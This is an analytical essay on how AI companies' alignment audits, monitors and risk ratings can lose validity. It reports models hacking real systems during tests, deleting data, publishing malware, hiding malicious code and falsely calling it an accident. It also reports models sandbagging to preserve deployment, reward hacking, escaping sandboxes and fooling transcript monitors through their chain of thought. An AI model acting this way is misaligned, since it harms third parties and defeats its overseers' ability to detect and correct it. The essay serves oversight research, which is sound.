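The follow-up also reports that automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This is suppression in Meyer and Gupta's sense, since the monitors had already recorded the problem.

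The training error matters for alignment metrics because many of them depend on what a model writes in its chain of thought. Opus 4.6 mentioned less often than Opus 4.5 that it was being tested, but *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's warning that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. The metric improved even though the problem it was supposed to detect had probably not gone away. Finding out whether the error was responsible would require a version of Opus 4.6 trained without it.

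### Awareness of testing in the audits

Anthropic has measured awareness of testing in several ways over the past year, and the results do not form a single series.

| Model | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Models before Sonnet 4.5 | Written signs of awareness in audits | 1–3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Written signs of awareness in audits | 10–15% |
| Mythos Preview | Audit turns with any sign of awareness | 7.6% |
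| Mythos Preview | Audit transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test | About 29% |
| Opus 5 | Audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Same | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | Same | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Same | 43% |

The first three figures come from *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, and the fourth from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The last four are from Anthropic's system cards.

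The two figures for Mythos Preview can both be correct. If 100 transcripts had ten turns each, 76 turns with signs of awareness could be spread over 29 transcripts. The transcript figure is more relevant to an audit, since a single moment of suspicion can affect everything the model does afterward. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that this suspicion was most common in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical information. The overall share of 29% therefore understates the problem in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model.

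The last four figures are easier to compare with one another. If each came from about 4,100 transcripts, as many as in the September audit, the difference between 35% and 36% could easily be chance, but the jump to 43% could not. Something other than the model could still have caused that jump, such as a new mix of scenarios or a change in how the judge distinguishes noticing a test from acting on it.

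As cheema complained about the card for Mythos 5.2, a share of 43% does not measure how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behavior. Suppose, for example, that a model acts recklessly in 1% of audit transcripts. If the test was the only reason it held back in one in 20 of the 43%, its rate without that awareness would be a little over 3%. If it never held back for that reason, the rate would still be 1%. Anthropic did estimate the effect for Mythos Preview in April. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with testing, the model became modestly more willing to comply with harmful instructions and misuse, but the effects on deception and power seeking were limited.

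Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. Apollo Research tested early versions of Opus 4.6 and found so much awareness of testing that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, so it gave no alignment assessment. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* objects that Anthropic treated this as a minor procedural matter when it should have been a serious warning. The objection is fair, though Apollo made a good decision. A missing result is less likely to mislead a manager than a favorable score the evaluator does not believe, if the manager asks why the result is missing.

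Apollo published findings on Muse Spark, a model from Meta. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes low rates of deception and little tendency toward reward hacking. It also reports that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed. The model often called scenarios "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it. It sometimes named Apollo and METR in its chain of thought.

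Recognizing a test did not always improve Muse Spark's behavior. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, it also took covert actions and deliberately did badly on tests to preserve its deployment. Its low deception score could therefore understate deception in some scenarios and overstate it in others. Apollo Research (2026) expects such distortions to become harder to detect, because more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have recognized a test.

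### Hacking exercises that reached real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during testing, several of its models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported on July 30 that its models had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations.

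The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker must retrieve secret text, the flag, from a target computer. Anthropic's testing partner had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in the public versions, so this was not ordinary use, although it had real consequences.

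| Model | What it did | How it saw the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records | A real company that it was allowed to attack |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated third party's system | Part of a replica of the internet, until it realized otherwise and stopped |
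| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Part of a simulation |

The first incident in the table was missing from the July report. Anthropic had used AI agents to search the 141,000 transcripts quickly, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR. The incident had gone unnoticed since January.

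Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

This is fairly reassuring about other cases in which a model reached the internet and did serious damage, but less so about misconduct that left no internet address in the transcript or that Claude did not recognize as misconduct. The number of known incidents rose by a third between July and September, although no new incidents had occurred. The total also depends on whether one counts incidents or runs, since the four incidents took place in seven separate runs.

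#### What Mythos 5 believed

Anthropic's first report in July described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, mainly because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that judgment and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from Claude's stated beliefs.

Most of the evidence for the changed assessment came from Mythos 5. To publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, the model had tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number and had registered an account with a disposable email address. Researchers showed each output from the incident separately to other copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions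 were followed by a clear acknowledgment of signs that it was on the real internet.

Researchers also replayed the session from two points before the attack, adding evidence that the systems were real. This made the model more likely to write that it might cause harm, but no less likely to continue. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that it was connected to the public internet. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it keep working, which the company calls biased reasoning. Anthropic did not find that the model knew it was being misleading.

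The biased reasoning could also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the chain of thought led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Removing the chain of thought is not a general solution, though. The same monitor flagged the internal research model because that model wrote about the harm it had caused, and flagged nothing without that written reasoning. A company that saw few alerts in either case could not have known whether the model had behaved well, persuaded the monitor, or written nothing incriminating.

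#### What the audits had found

Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both traits. Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for credentials. So Anthropic knew about the behavior but not how severe it could become.

Anthropic also had a faint warning about Mythos 5 itself. It trained two versions of the model. One included tasks designed to teach it to accept failure when it could succeed only by breaking a rule. The other left these tasks out, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on the alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and it scored about as well as Mythos Preview. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company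 now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

An evaluation aimed directly at biased reasoning showed a much clearer effect. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version that researchers later trained with more of these alignment tasks averaged about 2.8. The comparison is inexact because the later version was not the one Anthropic had rejected. But it suggests that the decline in the ordinary evaluations may have been real, and that those evaluations were too broad or too noisy to show how much it mattered.

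Anthropic also built simulations of the incidents and ran older and newer models through them. The results below are for five of the models.

| Model | Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise | Attempt to escape the sandbox | Average biased reasoning (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | About 4.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | About 4.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | About 4.1 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | About 1.7 |
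| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | About 1.6 |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the hacking exercise but slightly better than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on biased reasoning. Anthropic describes it as the model most likely to try to escape its sandbox, but the company's chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, at 70%. The models rank differently on these three tests, which were inspired by the same events, so a dashboard that included only one of them could easily mislead.

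The percentages are also poor estimates of real behavior. The investigator model was trying to provoke misconduct, and nobody knows how often real tasks create the same conditions. In every run with a severely harmful act, the tested model had correctly written that the situation was at least partly fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 may therefore be better behaved than a rate of about 30% suggests. They may also have learned, like Mythos 5, to assume they are in a simulation whenever that is convenient.

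#### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident while comparing two simulated networks, which it had seven models attack in a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs (about 8%), the models took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Unlike Anthropic's partner, the institute had connected the models to the internet on purpose, and it had not told them to stay off it, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

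In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code. When a user noticed the malware, the model rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and claimed it had included the malware by accident, according to The Record. Anthropic had not found any attempts at concealment like those in the British case in its own four incidents.

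The institute was not sure when the model understood that its actions were real. The record cannot settle this, because the main evidence of what a model believed is its written reasoning, which Anthropic's analysis showed can be unreliable. By August the institute had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

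### From "very low" to "low"

In April Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as very low, but higher than before. In late June it still described the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as very low. In its August risk report, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to low. The September system card for Fable 5.1 attributes the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures".

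A company can reasonably raise its estimate of a risk because it becomes less sure of its evidence. Suppose managers are 90% confident in tests that indicate a 0.1% chance of disaster, and believe the chance is 2% if the tests are wrong. Their overall estimate is 0.29%. If an incident reduces their confidence in the tests to 70%, the estimate rises to 0.67%, even though no test score has changed.

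Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on the tests that Anthropic built after the incidents, yet the underlying model it shares with Fable 5.1 received the worse risk rating. This suggests that Anthropic did not base the rating on test scores alone. But Anthropic made the correction only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records. The January incident had happened before Anthropic published its "very low" ratings in April and June.

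According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company retroactively changed its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for 11 months. The earlier assessment had assumed more protection than the classifiers provided.

### Lost validity and missing coverage

A test that has lost validity needs to be replaced or protected from training, while a test that never covered the behavior needs new scenarios or wider monitoring. The public records contain examples of both problems.

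The strongest evidence of lost validity comes from comparisons that hold most things constant. Anthropic found that one set of honeypots for Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled scenarios it had used in training. The share of those tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training, although the scenarios stayed the same. METR found that Opus 4.6 pretended to be aligned on reworded versions of some published test prompts but not on the originals. A company that used only the originals would have recorded an improvement that did not extend to slightly different wording.

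A reward can lose validity even faster. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was earning its honesty reward by piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers. The model had also begun leaving notes for "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one. Staff caught the problem before it could affect the finished model because they were reading the outputs as well as the scores. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point.

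Anthropic has also tested how quickly its training monitors would fail if a model tried to evade them. It asked Mythos Preview to disguise examples of reward hacking that the monitor reliably caught. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every example often enough to treat it as severe. When the model had up to ten rounds and could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the examples fell below that threshold. Anthropic doesn't train its models against these monitors, so the result is a forecast of what would happen if it did.

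The hacking incidents look much more like missing test coverage than the decay of an adequate test. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It had not been tracking biased reasoning closely either. Decay is less likely because the older models also misbehaved in Anthropic's simulations of the incidents. Opus 4.6 committed a severely harmful act in 21% of the hacking exercises and tried to leave its sandbox in 56% of the escape tests. The audits had apparently been missing this behavior since at least the start of the year.

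Monitoring had a similar gap. By the summer Anthropic was watching much of its staff's use of AI agents, but it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact, and it paid least attention to tests run by outside partners. An accurate dashboard of internal alerts could therefore have omitted all four incidents. OpenAI's internal monitoring also had gaps in coverage, which outside testers found in 2026.

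OpenAI's record also illustrates how an assessment can be correct about one behavior without covering another. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its July 9 finding that GPT-5.6 Sol did not appear to pose a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. The news about Hugging Face came twelve days later. Both can be true even if the same model was involved, because scheming is covert, and a model can attack a real company while openly trying to finish the exercise it was given. Apollo's result was also a comparison, so it would not have revealed a danger that all the models shared.

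The records do not show whether Anthropic's main audit score has become a worse guide to behavior over time. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 both got good scores and did things that alarmed the company, but two models are too few to establish a trend. They also had more access and skill than their predecessors, so they could have caused worse incidents even if the relationship between score and conduct had not changed. Settling the question would require rates of misconduct in real use for several generations of models, with the same monitoring coverage and severity standard for each.

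## Incentives and reporting inside AI companies

Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's audit score has lost validity, partly because Anthropic controls most of the evidence. The company writes many of its own tests, sets its risk thresholds, decides which incidents to report and edits the results for publication. Van Thiel and Leeuw warned that an organization in this position can exploit any gap between its indicators and its real performance.

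A company can publish a more definite account than its private one without reporting anything false. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. The public version of its August report described a significant speedup that had not yet reached that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

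If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.2, there would be about a 44% chance that the true value was above 2. The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close it was to the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic asks for internal criticism of its reports. A stress-testing review accompanied its sabotage report on Opus 4.6. For the August risk report, according to The Next Web, it gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model's review took 24 minutes and began with a disclosure of its own conflict of interest. Staff could check any specific omission it reported, but its approval would be very little evidence that the draft was sound, because Mythos 5 was one of the models under review and had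 a record of interpreting evidence in whatever way suited its task.

Admissions that hurt a company deserve more weight than its reassurances. Among the limitations of the August report, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common, and its models may be better at covert action, than it believes.

### METR's reviews

The most detailed outside criticism comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the March 2026 version of the report on Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted text and a draft of the internal stress-testing review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible.

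METR was much less impressed by the argument. It assessed 15 claims and found significant problems with the reasoning behind seven of them, including the main conclusion, but rejected none. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment, because Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios without studying in depth how awareness of being tested affected the model's behavior. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehavior, so METR thought it might have missed other things. Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on what the model could do by itself was a small staff survey, which METR did not trust to catch worrying new abilities.

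METR was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Nobody knew then that an early version had broken into outside systems during a test in January. The break-in didn't happen during public use, so METR's statement was correct, but a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence when nobody has searched the records thoroughly.

Anthropic also gave METR information that was not in the report. Its scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of them, though staff had done basic checks on those tasks. Its experiments on secret side tasks had flaws that probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. Learning of these flaws made METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried about undetected errors elsewhere. METR dropped another objection after a private explanation. It did not publish the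 explanation, so readers cannot judge it.

METR was harsher in its May review of the February risk report's section on automated research, where it accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a survey of 16 people, which made the result look more reassuring. METR published an original and an updated review and recommended the original, which shows what was wrong with the report before Anthropic revised it.

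The reviews differ greatly in how much evidence METR saw. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither. After hearing from Anthropic, the reviewers made small changes to wording and methodology but kept all their conclusions. Reviewers who rely only on a company's report can find faulty reasoning in it, but they can hardly discover that the company left out contrary evidence.

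### Redactions

METR had much more access for its study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the study for eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not request or receive access to try unreleased models.

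In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 times or three times the earlier one. But a notice at the top of the report warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

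Readers can still examine the benchmark analysis. Its main estimate is 1.9 times the old rate of progress, but other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could reasonably believe that progress had hardly accelerated or that its rate had nearly tripled. METR had more evidence for choosing between these possibilities, but the public version omits most of it.

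According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, since competitors would benefit from a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research. It is also commercially convenient, and readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an awkward result. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who oversees its risk policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

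METR had the right to say when its conclusions depended on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In March, by contrast, it had judged that the five redactions in the sabotage report made little difference to its conclusions and that publishing those passages would not have told the public much more about the risk. The November study dealt with the kind of information a competitor would want, so the change does not prove that Anthropic has become more secretive.

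The loss is serious because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists should not have to do this. She thought METR's August report on the hacking of Hugging Face came fairly close to her ideal, since a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The November study was much further from that ideal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, but suggests that Congress should demand the full version.

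### Whether METR is too close to the companies

METR gets most of its funding from donations. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones, though the companies give it extensive free use of their models.

METR can investigate an AI company from the inside only with that company's permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes the consequences. Companies could leave the project silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions in order to maintain good relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One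 reader objected in a comment below the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out a weak claim is normal good practice, but it creates bias if an evaluator does so more readily when the claim would annoy a company. Checking for this would require comparing the claims METR dropped with the flattering ones it kept.

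METR has also published things that a captured evaluator would probably have avoided. It reported that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, in which AI systems run without human knowledge or permission. In November it questioned whether Anthropic had still been below its threshold for automated research in July. Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold, shortly before the company announced that it had. However, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low in the sabotage review and in both reviews on automated research, possibly because Anthropic was right. METR has not yet shown publicly what it would do if it disagreed with a company's overall conclusion and the company objected.

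METR now works even more closely with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions, but its staff need Anthropic's computers and offices to do their work, so they depend on the company operationally. The arrangement probably makes METR better at finding problems and also gives it more to lose from a dispute with Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter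 as well as access. A second evaluator could run repeatable tests, so readers would not have to rely on one group's relationship with the company.

### Dismissals and departures at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

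Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator could still break a rule about what to share, and a company could also enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrassed it. An outsider would need to see the rules, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar cases to decide between these possibilities. Both sides also have an interest in how people see the dismissals.

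In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was entirely in the right, because colleagues who are unsure what is allowed may avoid even permitted disagreement. But the letter does not measure how the remaining staff behave. The number of concerns they raise would be hard to interpret, since it could fall because people were afraid or because there were fewer problems. An anonymous survey by an outside body would be better evidence.

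David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism deserves attention because he was in a good position to know how test results become published statements. But outsiders can't tell from a general criticism of the culture which statements to distrust, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff.

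OpenAI's reply has some support. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in September, for the second time in three months, after AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The pause is evidence that OpenAI reacts to incidents, but not that a worrying score alone would make it stop.

### Evidence of selection and suppression

If a company trained several versions of a model and released the one with the best audit score, that selection would inflate the score. There is no direct evidence that this has happened. In the clearest public example, Anthropic did the opposite and chose the more usable version of Mythos 5 over the one with slightly better alignment scores. Because the choice wasn't based on those scores, it probably did not inflate Mythos 5's score. The decision was closer to suppression, because Anthropic disregarded a difference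 that later seemed important, though at the time it was small enough to be chance.

One decision between two versions is weak evidence of what companies usually do. Companies may also select less visibly, by adjusting a model until it passes. Outsiders could check for this only if companies published how many versions they had scored and the scores of those they rejected.

The evidence on release pressure is also thin. Companies have a commercial incentive to make models usable, and Mythos Preview had only 24 hours of alignment review before wide internal use. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought this might have contributed to the recent incidents but did not point to a specific case. Chan has written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic cofounder,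 so he may be better informed than most outsiders. None of this shows that a deadline ever changed an alignment score. To find out, investigators would need the kind of access to emails and staff that Wells Fargo's directors gave their own investigators.

There is much more evidence of suppression. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments, and the company left out of its public report how close an estimate was to a threshold and redacted most of METR's best evidence. METR contributed too, by trying not to invite obvious comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety in its report on them. The New York school administrators in Meyer and Gupta's example had a similar aim, but METR disclosed what it had done and why.

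Van Thiel and Leeuw describe a deliberate paradox, in which an organization hides poor results or obstructs an audit. Anthropic's behavior mostly does not fit this description, because the company invited METR in and let it publish disagreements. The dismissals at OpenAI would fit better if the company had fired people for helping an evaluator, but whether it did is disputed. An unintended paradox, which requires no attempt to mislead, is still possible at both companies.

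Redactions also mislead outsiders, a different audience from the one misled in most of the older cases. Anthropic's managers can read the redacted passages, so a redaction does not by itself make their internal dashboard less valid, but it does prevent outsiders from spotting mistakes in it. At BP and Wells Fargo, bad news failed to reach the directors. There is no good public evidence on whether this also happens at Anthropic or OpenAI. Finding out would require comparing what their boards received before a release with the test results and staff objections that existed at the time.

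## Remedies and how well they have worked

METR's reviews are a recent attempt to correct for the weaknesses of an organization's own scores. Public agencies and firms have tried older remedies, such as changing the measure, keeping the measurement date secret or having someone else collect the data. Few of the people who recommended these remedies had tested them first, and the remedies AI companies have added are too new to have a long record.

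### Indicator rotation

Indicator rotation means deliberately replacing or varying measures so that nobody relies on any one of them for long. According to van Thiel and Leeuw's summary, Meyer and Gupta advise organizations to use several uncorrelated indicators that vary but remain comparable. They also advise setting targets and comparing results over time, with other organizations and between internal units.

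Positive learning and selection remove the spread in performers' scores, and introducing a new measure on which performers still differ restores it. Using several measures at once makes perverse learning harder, because a trick that raises one score may not raise the others. Keeping measures comparable over time counters suppression, because an organization could otherwise hide a decline by changing the measure.

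Using several measures helps more when they fail independently. Three tests that each miss a reckless model 30% of the time will all miss it only 2.7% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated. If a company wrote all three from the same templates, they might all miss it nearly 30% of the time.

Meyer and Gupta's term "uncorrelated" is too strict if taken literally, because four measures that have no correlation with one another cannot all have a correlation above 0.5 with the same behavior. A better aim is measures with unrelated errors. If four such measures each have a correlation of 0.6 with the behavior, they will have a correlation of 0.36 with one another, and their average will have a correlation of 0.83 with the behavior. Uncorrelated measures make more sense when performance has several separate parts, such as honesty and caution.

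Adding measures also raises costs and can increase pressure. Managers may ignore most of them, as supervisors did at the retail bank that kept revising its bonus plan.

#### Job training in the United States

The best-documented case of changing measures in response to gaming is a federal program that trained poor people for jobs. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) follows the program from the early 1980s. More than 620 local centers ran the training, and those that beat their targets received slightly larger budgets.

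| Change by the Department of Labor | Problem it addressed | How centers responded |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day limit on keeping inactive trainees enrolled, 1980s | Centers had kept unsuccessful trainees on their books for two or three years | Picked the most favorable day within the 90 days |
| Follow-up three months after enrollment ended, 1990 | Centers favored quick placements over lasting skills | Helped trainees stay employed until the 13th week |
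| No more rewards for a low cost per placement, 1990 | The measure discouraged longer training | Not studied |
| Six-month follow-up, earnings before and after training, satisfaction surveys, 2000 | Centers had reason to choose applicants who would do well anyway | Not yet studied in 2003 |

The 90-day limit let centers choose when to close a trainee's case, and they recorded whether the trainee had a job on that day. Centers typically closed the cases of employed trainees at once, waited for the others to find work, and closed the remaining cases when the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke calculated that employment rates would have been about 20% lower if centers had recorded them on the last day of training. The centers that timed case closures this way the most produced the smallest gains in earnings per trainee, possibly because the timing took resources away from training.

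After the 1990 change, nine of the 11 administrators who answered a survey said their centers had begun tracking trainees through the three-month follow-up period. Some centers paid for childcare, transportation or clothing, and some pressed employers to keep a trainee until the third month. The administrators reported no contact after the third month. Some of this help may have been valuable, since a person who has held a job for three months is more likely to keep it. But the measure was meant to encourage better training, and part of the centers' response was short-term support timed to the new deadline.

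Courty and Marschke believe the department was learning from experience and its measures improved. This is plausible, because each new measure covered a longer period and was harder to influence on a single day. But they acknowledge other possible causes, and training vendors had lobbied against the cost measure. There was also no similar program with unchanged measures for comparison. *Performance Standards and Improving Government Performance* cites a 2002 report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency, which found that gaming still affected who got access to services.

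A measure that correlates well with the goal before it is used may still be unsafe to adopt. Marschke and Courty, in *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems*, present a model in which an organization discovers only over time how people will game a measure, so the correlation changes after adoption. For example, an employment rate might identify the best training centers at first but stop doing so once the centers learn that their budgets depend on it.

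The department took eight to ten years between major revisions, partly because checking its measures against real benefits was expensive. One experiment at 16 centers took seven years and cost more than $21 million. An AI company can run thousands of test sessions in a few days, so it could revise its measures much faster. Companies already replace tests often, but usually because models have saturated them or an incident has exposed a gap. Planned rotation would mean retiring a test while it still seemed to work, which would be wasteful for tests that last well, as some expert-written benchmarks have.

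### Replacing a test without losing the trend

Results from a new test can't be compared with earlier ones. When the school district that Koretz and colleagues studied changed tests, scores immediately fell by half a school year, and the published results alone did not show why.

Scale linking avoids this break. A company runs the old and new tests on the same models for a period, works out which new score corresponds to which old one, and then retires the old test. The simplest method matches the averages and the spreads of the two tests:

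old-scale score = *m*₁ + (*s*₁/*s*₂) × (new score − *m*₂)

Here *m*₁ and *s*₁ are the mean and standard deviation on the old test, and *m*₂ and *s*₂ are those on the new one. Suppose three models misbehave in 10%, 8% and 6% of sessions on the old test and in 25%, 20% and 15% on the new, harder one. The means are 8 and 20 and the standard deviations are 2 and 5, so the formula reduces to 0.4 times the new score. A fourth model takes only the new test and misbehaves in 10% of sessions. Its score converts to 4% on the old scale, which continues the trend without a break.

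The link between old and new scores is misleading if models have already learned to do well on the old test specifically. In the next example, the first three models behave equally badly on the new test, even though their scores on the old test kept improving.

| Model | Old test | New test | Trend if linked at model 3 | Trend if linked at model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
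| 2 | 8% | 25% | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 25% | 6% | 10% |
| 4 | Not run | 20% | 4.8% | 8% |

A company that ran both tests only on model 3 would conclude that 25% on the new test equals 6% on the old one and multiply later scores by 0.24. Its chart would show misbehavior falling by more than half, from 10% to 4.8%, although it fell by only a fifth on the new test. Every later converted score would include the false improvement, and after the company had retired the old test, nobody would have a reason to look for the error.

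The overlap should therefore include models from before staff began training or tuning with the old test in mind. In the example, the new score is 2.5 times the old one for model 1, 3.1 times for model 2 and 4.2 times for model 3. A rising ratio suggests that the old test has lost validity, but it could also rise because the new test covers something different, such as very long sessions, in which the models have not improved. A third test that differs from both would help distinguish these explanations.

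Linking also requires enough sessions. With 400 sessions per test, the factor of 0.24 from model 3 could plausibly be from 0.14 to 0.34, which puts model 4 between 2.8% and 6.8%, before counting the error in its own score. For rarer behavior, the uncertainty would be much larger.

AI companies can often put the whole trend on one scale by running older models through the new test, as Anthropic does with its audits. They can also run a new monitor on last year's transcripts. Linking old scores to new ones is still useful when a company has deleted the old models or transcripts.

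### Audit tests that carry no stakes

An audit test is a second test of the same thing, given to a sample, with no reward or penalty attached to the result. It can expose both perverse learning and inflation from selection, because nobody has prepared for it or used it to choose the best performers. Van Thiel and Leeuw think the ideal way to detect a performance paradox is to compare reported and actual performance, and an audit test is a practical approximation of that comparison.

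The best evidence that retesting works comes from Koretz's district and Chicago, where retests showed that some gains in the official scores were false. Using small samples kept costs down, but permission to retest can be hard to get.

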